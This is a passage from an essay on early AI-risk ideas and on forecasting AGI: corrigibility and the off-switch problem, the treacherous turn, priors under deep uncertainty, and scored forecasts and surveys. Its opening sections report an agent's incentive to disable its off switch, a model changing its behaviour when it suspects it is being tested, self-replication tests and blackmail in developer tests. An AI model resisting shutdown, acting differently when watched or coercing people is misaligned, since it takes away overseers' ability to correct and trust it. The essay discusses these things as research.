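The first commenter's last claim in 2010 was that AI builders could treat work on Friendly AI only as "hopeful pointers". The history of corrigibility is a good test of that claim. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI and elsewhere set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and tried to solve it mathematically.

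Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off first, which has a 20% chance of happening. It can expect 8 points if it leaves the off switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. One proposed solution is to give the agent 10 points whenever someone switches it off. It can then expect 10 points either way and has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If it would lose 0.1 points by maintaining the switch, it will let the switch break. Soares and colleagues found that none of the methods they examined had all the properties they wanted.

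Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, adopts much the same goal as the 2015 work. It states the goal in ordinary language, without a formula for the value of being switched off. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist correction and shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

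Another early idea, Bostrom's "treacherous turn", is that an AI might behave well while it is weak and being watched, then stop once it is strong. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's constitution, which asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema complains that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, which someone worried about a treacherous turn would want to know.

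Other developers have used the early warnings to decide what to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it had outside researchers check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. They found that the versions they tested were not effective at it. In 2025 Google DeepMind added levels of "instrumental reasoning" to its safety framework, to judge when a model might be able to undermine human control. The terms these developers use suggest that they drew on earlier work, though engineers might have thought of such tests without Omohundro or Bostrom.

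Most of MIRI's formal work had no such use. Its researchers studied how an agent could trust a successor that reasons by the same rules, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The last of these led to a theorem in 2016, but the algorithm behind it is far too slow to be practical. Developers train and test language models without any of these results, as Karnofsky had more or less expected in 2012. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the main line of research MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024 MIRI was putting policy, communications and governance research ahead of technical alignment work, and it aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development.

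MIRI doesn't take this as a sign that the theory was unnecessary. Its researchers think developers are building systems without the understanding they would need to make a superintelligence safe. When companies ignore a theory, that shows only that they can make products without it. Still, the first commenter was right about what developers would do. Developers took concepts and warnings from the early work and tested them on real models, but did not rely on any of its designs.

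The early writing also affected which systems were built. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning people not to build AGI carelessly. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman thought Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

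## Whether deep uncertainty allows a probability

Today's forecasters can study existing AI models. In 2010 nobody had that evidence, but people still had to decide how much time or money to spend preparing for AGI. They faced deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a problem or the probabilities to put into it. Some people think that anyone in this position should refuse to give a probability. Others reply that nobody can really refuse, because whatever a person does next makes sense only under some probabilities.

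### Uncertainty in the exponent

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson looks back on a podcast he recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009. He said then that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but was radically uncertain how long it would take. His "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning he did not even know how many digits the number of years would have, and thousands of years seemed plausible. When Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief, Aaronson repeated the claim.

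A log-uniform distribution is a natural way to express this. It gives the same probability to every tenfold range, so a wait of 10 to 100 years is as likely as one of 1,000 to 10,000. If the wait must be between *a* and *b* years, the chance that it ends within *t* years is

log(*t*/*a*) / log(*b*/*a*).

Suppose someone in 2010 chose limits of 1 and 10,000 years for the wait until AGI. The average wait is nearly 1,100 years, but the chance of AGI within 16 years is log 16 / log 10,000, or 30%. With a lower limit of 10 years, the chance falls to log 1.6 / log 1,000, or 7%. The upper limit matters much less. Raising it from 10,000 years to a million, with the lower limit still at one year, only reduces the chance from 30% to 20%.

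A person who starts with the range from 1 to 10,000 years and sees no AGI in the first ten ends up with exactly the second distribution. Choosing a lower limit of ten years in 2010 therefore meant ruling out AGI before 2020. That was reasonable, since no machine could then hold an ordinary conversation. But it took some knowledge of AI, so someone who claimed to have none could not have used that limit.

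Neither figure is negligible. Even with the lower limit of ten years, the chance of AGI within 30 years is 16%. Aaronson told MIRI in 2013 that his priorities would change if he put significant weight on AGI arriving in the next few decades, and 16% is arguably significant.

The choice of scale matters even more than the limits. If the person in 2010 had spread the probability evenly over the years from 1 to 10,000, instead of over the exponents, the chance within 16 years would have been 15/9,999, or 0.15%, which is 200 times lower than 30%. Someone who knows nothing about AI has no reason to prefer one scale to the other. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2021) notes in *Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response* that statisticians gave up looking for truly uninformative starting probabilities about 20 years earlier, because a distribution that is uninformative on one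 scale can be informative on another.

By 2023 Aaronson thought he had misjudged the burden of proof. He had been right that no trend reliably pointed to a date for human-level AI. But he had demanded evidence from people who predicted dramatic change and not from people who predicted that things would stay much the same. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

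In partial defence, Aaronson said that Yudkowsky and nearly everyone else had also failed to foresee how far developers would get by scaling up neural networks. Ray Kurzweil came closest, but he gave such precise dates for other things that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he should have predicted what happened. When he saw the evidence during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a temporary job working on safety at OpenAI.

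This defence holds for Aaronson's forecast but not for how he used it. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, commented that researchers in 2010 believed they understood learning well enough to know that such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method. They were overconfident in a theory, and Aaronson did not make that mistake. His own error is clearer in another story he tells. In 2014 he thought that someone should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying, and dropped the idea.

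### Two readings of the same ignorance

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, also started from ignorance but favoured going ahead. He wrote that nobody had any real idea what changes the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new, and that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of AI. He concluded that the right response to forecasts of human extinction is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely. He distrusted long chains of argument about AI risk because he thought destruction is much easier to describe than how a society might adapt, so people who keep arguing tend to become more pessimistic.

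Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not possible. Americans had lived for decades with little radical technological change and with their country dominant abroad, and he thought radical change was now coming whatever anyone did. He saw the remaining question as whether people would get something in return for the upheaval. He expected great benefits from AI, did not want China to take the lead, and saw no prospect of international cooperation. He also supported AI safety work and had funded some.

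The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on 30 March in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would see their uncertainty about what it would do as a reason to relax.

Alexander then looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considered three.

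- *Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the starting estimate should be close to zero.* Alexander answered that people can pick a different set of cases. By his count, more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, which would put the starting estimate close to 100%.
- *Extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%.* This works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone can shrink the figure by thinking of more harmless things that the aliens might want.
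- *Nobody has proved the danger, so people should assume that there is none.* Early in 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

A reader on Astral Codex Ten called the third move "null hypothesis football" because each side tries to make the other bear the burden of proof. Alexander's own rule is that someone with no information about a statement should assign it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure requires a specific argument. He put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%.

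Cowen replied the same day, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that Alexander had grossly misrepresented him. Cowen said Alexander had left out his main point, that AI was coming anyway, along with the argument about China and the idea that some uncertainty cannot be expressed in probabilities. He added that people might not be able to make AI safer until they had seen more of it.

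Cowen's complaint is largely fair. His case for going ahead rests on the alternatives, not on a claim that AI will be fine because nobody can predict it, and Alexander hardly discusses that case. But it includes many medium-term predictions, such as that governments will not stop AI, that rivals will not cooperate, and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. Someone who is radically agnostic about the effects of AI cannot be confident of the last one. Cowen's statement that extinction is a "distant possibility" has the same problem, because it is an estimate, and ignorance alone doesn't support a low estimate any better than a high one.

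Alexander's 50% rule has a flaw similar to the one he found in counting scenarios. Someone who knows nothing about AI could apply it separately to "AI will destroy humanity", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". The three probabilities would add up to 150%, although at most one of the statements can be true. The rule gives a consistent answer only after somebody has chosen the questions. Alexander's 33% does not come from the rule, but his post doesn't show how he reached it.

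The two of them were also talking about different spans of time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* pointed out that people who can't foresee a technology's long-term effects can still tell that a particular nuclear reactor design might melt down. Similarly, a printer in 1450 could have predicted that a workshop full of paper might burn, even though nobody could have predicted what printing would do to the Church.

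Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post written on the day of Alexander's reply, offered the kind of specific case for calm that Alexander had asked for. The blogger observed that computers had become enormously better at chess, essays and conversation without once resisting a person who wanted to switch them off, and compared them to knives, which don't cut anyone by themselves however sharp they become. This argument has the advantage that evidence can count against it, and some now does, including the blackmail in Anthropic's tests and the break-ins of 2026.

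### A number from near-ignorance

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out what probability a person with very little information should give in 2020 to AGI being built by the end of 2036. The hypothetical person goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and learns only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it also costs no more than a human worker.

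He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value of this chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 failed years this is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

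Davidson rejected this figure because of what the same rule would have implied in 1956, which is a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% in the first ten. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the second figure rises to 99%. Anyone who has seen an ambitious research project knows better than that. He therefore used a more general formula for the probability that the next attempt succeeds:

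E(*p*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Here 1/*N* is the probability of success on the first attempt, and *v* controls how slowly failures reduce the probability for later attempts. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson preferred an *N* of about 300, with *v* = 1, which gives even odds of success within 299 years. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the following year is 1/364, and the chance within the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%.

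He chose *N* by looking at other cases, such as 11 scientific and technological achievements that had taken a median of 75 years. He thought that any value from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable, and that others could reasonably differ by a further factor of three. His range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

The probability also depends on what counts as an attempt. Researchers and computing power were both increasing quickly, so measuring attempts by either one instead of by years puts many more attempts in the next 16 years than in an average 16 years of the past. Davidson's central estimate was 4% with attempts measured in years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. He got his highest figure, 28%, by using computing power, assuming a high chance of early success and starting the count in 2000, which discards most of the record of failure. He then combined several versions,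 with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high one of 18%.

Davidson's conclusion that decades of failed attempts don't show that AGI must be far off, though people often say they do, holds under all these changes. If *N* is 1,000, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. Anyone who put the chance by 2036 at 1% was relying almost entirely on how hard they would have expected AGI to be before anyone tried.

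A reader of the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and called the result useless. Davidson's reply, in his report, is that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI might need. He expected any other reasonable way to change the answer by less than a factor of two, provided that people kept the same view of how hard the problem was. That is plausible, but the formula only converts a view about difficulty into a probability of AGI by a certain date, so the view itself still needs some other basis.

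The same methods can be applied to the position of the two commenters on LessWrong.

| Starting assumption in 2010 | Chance of AGI within 16 years |
|---|---|
| Every year from 1 to 10,000 equally likely | 0.15% |
| Davidson's formula with *N* = 300, counting years from 1956 | 4% |
| Log-uniform from 10 to 10,000 years | 7% |
| Laplace's rule, counting years from 1956 | 23% |
| Log-uniform from 1 to 10,000 years | 30% |

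The second and third rows deserve more trust than the others because each draws on existing knowledge, either of how long big projects take or of the state of AI in 2010. The person in isolation also lacks a great deal of information, since Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems were. Just assuming that no AGI would arrive by 2025 reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

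### A range in place of a point

Many economists and philosophers would refuse to assign a probability to claims about artificial general intelligence. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds or count similar cases, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. An insurer faces risk from house fires, while somebody launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* the same year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him denying that practical judgement can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument.

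Later theorists developed this into imprecise probability, which represents a person's state of mind as a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person who must give a single number will probably say 50% for drawing a red ball from either urn, which hides the fact that they know the proportions only in the first. With imprecise probabilities, they can say 50% for the first urn and give a range from 0% to 100% for the second.

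Defenders of single numbers can reasonably reply that someone can give 50% to red from both urns and still expect to learn from the second, by spreading probability over its possible contents. If the first ten balls from each urn are red, this person will change the estimate for the second urn but not for the first. The stronger argument for ranges is that the person has no basis for choosing exactly how to spread the probability. As the table above shows, people with the same information can choose starting assumptions that give answers 200 times apart.

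Holmes (2019), in slides on the statistician James Berger's work, describes two ways to handle this uncertainty. One is to update a whole set of starting assumptions and report how much the results vary. The other is to put probabilities on the assumptions and average over them. Davidson did the first when he gave a range of 1% to 18%, and the second when he gave 8%.

Averaging probability estimates can hide how far apart they are. Suppose someone thinks the risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, depending on how AI training works. The average is about 15%, which the person is sure is wrong. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns of this problem when estimates span several orders of magnitude. If the person has to bet today, 15% is still the right figure to use, since it gives the correct average loss. If an experiment could show which of the two figures is correct, the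 spread is more useful than the average, because it shows that the experiment is worth paying for.

A range of probabilities can also be too wide to learn from. In Davidson's formula, someone who claims complete ignorance might refuse to limit *N* or *v*. With *N* = 1.01 and *v* = 1,000,000, the chance of AGI next year is still 99% after 64 years of failure, and with a huge *N* it is nearly zero. The person's range therefore runs from almost 0% to almost 100% in 1956, in 2020 and in every later year without AGI. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, which Elkin discusses in a thesis on imprecise probability. To learn from the years of failure, the person would have to rule out some values of *N* or *v* at the start.

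Another objection is that people who use a range of probabilities may turn down a certain profit. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on an uncertain statement. The first loses $10 if the statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But a person whose range is 10% to 80% may turn down both, because the first looks bad at 80% and the second looks bad at 10%. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. That conclusion seems too strong, because somebody who knows that both bets are coming can see that the pair is profitable without having any probability for the statement. The example does show that people with ranges need to plan several choices together.

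### Estimates that governments use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if companies or academics do so. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can explain any particular figure for the risk of extinction from AI.

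A probability could be justified by past cases, by theory or by personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, but no past case is much like losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with a count of small ones, but nobody has an equally good theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

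Aaronson once put the risk from the classic scenario of a runaway AI at about 2%. He later joked that he had taken the geometric mean of 50%, which his friends in the AI safety community might think sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 2.2%), so that both groups would sneer at him.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they never go below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better.

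This calculation makes the problem look worse than it is. The two forecasters differ only on the rarest events, and the rest of the score is noise, so checking only the low forecasts would reveal the fault much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 1 in 23,000. The objection about past cases is more serious, because nobody has 1,000 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and skill at forecasting floods or elections may not carry over.

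Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who works on models of AI risk, replied on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. His first point is right about their 2024 essay, which left their reasons for expecting restrictions to increase the risk to a later essay. They can answer the second by saying that those who want to limit other people's freedom carry the burden of proof, but that is a political principle and gives no information about how dangerous AI is.

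Another reader pointed out that any two people who give the same figure, such as 5%, may be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Astronomers can say how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them.

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a farewell post by a member who ran a reading group on LessWrong, had gone further. It argued that people should first ask how uncertain a calculated probability is. If it is too uncertain, "the data supports no conclusions", and they should build a model and test it. People who worried about asteroids had built telescopes, sent out probes and fired projectiles at targets in laboratories. The post argued that those who worried about AI should likewise run experiments to learn how AI systems represent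 their goals and whether people can confine those systems. It said thought experiments might suggest what to test but should not change anyone's beliefs.

The advice about experiments was good, and laboratories have since followed much of it, but the rule against concluding anything beforehand is harder to follow. One reader replied that a person who picks one hypothesis to test out of thousands has already judged it more promising than the rest. Another warned that researchers might study whatever was easy to test and neglect more important questions. The member also broke the rule in the same post, by describing the odds of human extinction as unacceptably high and announcing that all of their charitable donations would go to research on ageing.

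### What a decision implies

Donating to research on ageing instead of AI safety reveals something about a person's beliefs, but not a specific probability. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the chance of a loss is above 5%, as it was for the shipowner deciding whether to stay in port. Someone who declines the precaution acts as though the chance is lower, whether or not they have thought of a number. An observer can't tell whether their estimate is 4% or one in a billion, or whether they doubt that the precaution works.

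This suggests starting from the decision. In a comment on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a researcher on a project to model AI risk advised people to first find the probability at which they would change their minds, because a probability of disaster matters only for particular choices. If the threshold for taking a precaution is 5%, people who put the risk at 10% and 60% can agree to take it. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% would not settle the decision, because it extends to both sides of the threshold.

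Sometimes one option does fairly well across the whole range. In this invented example, a society has to decide what to do about a new AGI, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

| Choice | Loss if the AGI is safe | Loss if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build it at once | 0 | 100 |
| Build it in stages, with tests and a way to stop | 2 | 30 |
| Do not build it | 20 | 20 |

Building in stages has the lowest average loss if the probability of danger is anywhere between 3% and 64%, so people whose estimates differ widely within that range can agree on it. They can also reach it without probabilities, by comparing how much worse each choice could turn out than the best one available. Building at once could be worse by 80, not building by 20, and building in stages by 10. If Cowen is right that nobody can prevent AGI, not building is no longer an option, but building in stages still has a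 lower average loss than building at once whenever the probability of danger is above 3%.

A rule of this kind still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which possibilities belong in the table. If the table had another column for a hostile country building AGI first, with a loss of 200 for a society that had not built its own, not building could look like the riskiest choice. Anyone who leaves that column out is treating the possibility as too unlikely to matter, which is a rough estimate of its probability.

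The result also depends heavily on the 30 in the middle row, which is based on the assumption that tests would catch most of the danger. If a dangerous AGI would behave well in tests and could not be stopped afterwards, building in stages would still lead to a loss of 90. Building in stages would then be the best choice only if the probability of danger were between about 17% and 20%, and a society that wanted to avoid the worst regrets would not build the AGI at all. The decision depends more on whether people could find and correct an AGI's faults in time than on whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

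## How long-range forecasts and AI forecasts have turned out

Estimates of how dangerous AGI is, or how soon it will come, rely heavily on people's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' records can show whose judgement to trust on rare events. Still, researchers have scored forecasts made decades in advance, and many forecasts about AI can now be checked.

### World politics, 25 years ahead

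In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to estimate the probabilities of events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. In both rounds, participants estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. The second round also had 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away.

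The table gives average Brier scores, where 0 is perfect. Two mechanical methods serve as baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other always gives the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Question and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
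| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists only matched the baselines over five years but clearly beat them over 10 and 25. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared weapons within 25 years and 9% to the others, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but the specialists did no better than the generalists, and errors grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

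*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further analysis of the same data, scores how well forecasters ranked the events. A score of 1 means forecasters gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that didn't, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 25-year nuclear questions, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. The analysis attributes these scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

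The result is encouraging but narrow. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries that declared weapons, so a specialist who was right about those three would look very good. Tetlock had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they spent only about a minute on each country.

Many of the forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the period grew. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Most people who started at 10% or more ended below the figure this calculation gives. The same mistake is easy to make about AGI, because a 3% chance of arrival each year sounds much less bold than the equivalent 53% chance within 25 years.

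### Grading the futurists

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel grade the list, and it judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications, however, about 80% had, which Albright attributed to steady trends towards lower costs and greater capability. Kahn and Wiener's confidence was therefore about right in fields where they had a trend to follow, but far too high in the others.

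Kurzweil's record suggests that forecasts are also less accurate the further ahead they are made. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2009 counted 42% as true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions for 2019 from the same 1999 book, and they rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half false.

These percentages depend heavily on how strictly graders interpret the forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55% to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so a strict grader would mark the forecast false, although it was close enough to be useful for planning. The paper also cites a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon. In 2000 that was true of new cars, but the average for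 all cars on the road was about 22.

Open Philanthropy concludes that such imprecision makes old forecasts hard to assess. Karnofsky was more willing to judge them, and in 2022 he commissioned a study of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He decided that the record of futurists seemed "fine", with Asimov impressive and Heinlein poor. The programmer Dan Luu disagreed after grading several futurists himself, and gave Kurzweil only 7%. Kurzweil's own reviews gave him 86% and 94%, which suggests that such scores depend as much on the grader as on the forecaster. Forecasts with a number, a date and an agreed judge avoid most of these problems, and people began to make more of them about AI after 2010.

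### When researchers expect AGI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950, for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

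Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and this finding became well known. AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it is no longer evidence that experts have no special knowledge.

Repeatedly predicting that AGI was 20 years away could have been reasonable, even though it looks foolish in hindsight. Someone trying to roll a particular number on a 20-sided die should likewise expect to need 20 more rolls, however many have already failed. If the chance of AGI had really been 50% in every 20-year period since 1950, the chance of seeing none by 2012 would have been 0.5^3.1, or about 12%. The long wait is therefore evidence against the early optimists, but weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

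Surveys are a better guide to what a whole field thinks, because famous or bold people don't dominate them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues have surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

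| Survey | Researchers | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. That difference in wording changed the answer by about five times as much as forecasts shifted over the year in which ChatGPT became famous. Researchers also gave later dates when Grace's team named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for a year.

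Respondents to an earlier survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, gave even odds that AI would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040. The later date in the 2016 survey doesn't mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, because Müller and Bostrom asked about a lower bar and included people who had come to conferences on AGI.

The spread of the surveys' forecasts is more useful than their midpoints. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A planner who read only the 2047 date would have missed the reason to prepare early.

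### The biological anchors forecast

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to replace such hunches with a calculation. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford that much. The estimates of the computation needed, called "anchors", came mostly from biology. Some started from the computation a human brain performs, and one from all the computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050.

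That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) blames mainly one number. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Later data showed it growing 10.7-fold. If a developer needs 10^12 times more effective compute than in 2020, and it grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

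12 / log₁₀ *g* years,

which is about 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and 12 years if it is 10.7.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled annually. The main source for the estimate was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general intelligence, and warned that algorithmic progress was the least-studied part of the model. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones.

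When the analyst John Crox put the new figures into Davidson's updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. But nobody yet knows the true date, so 2030 can only be checked against current opinion.

A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the method was at fault. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is fairly close. If five guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. But multiplying doesn't work when the forecaster has no idea of one of the values. The reply points out that more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which had no bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors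 cancelled out and that removing them barely changes the date. That supports the date, but it also means those anchors added little knowledge.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the date had come out too early to be respectable. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had used almost the only study of algorithmic progress then available. The commenter replied that when Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, about five other changes to the model had also made the forecast earlier, so Cotra had had plenty of room for judgement. Outsiders can't settle this, but they can more easily check a criticism by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. He pointed out that Cotra used single values for important inputs, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which made the forecast's range too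 narrow. The model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

### A tournament, and a mathematics contest

The extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

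By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate across all of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress on AI, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

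| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four events were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The real evidence is much weaker because better language models raised all four together. It is still evidence against trusting a general forecasting record over knowledge of AI on questions about AI.

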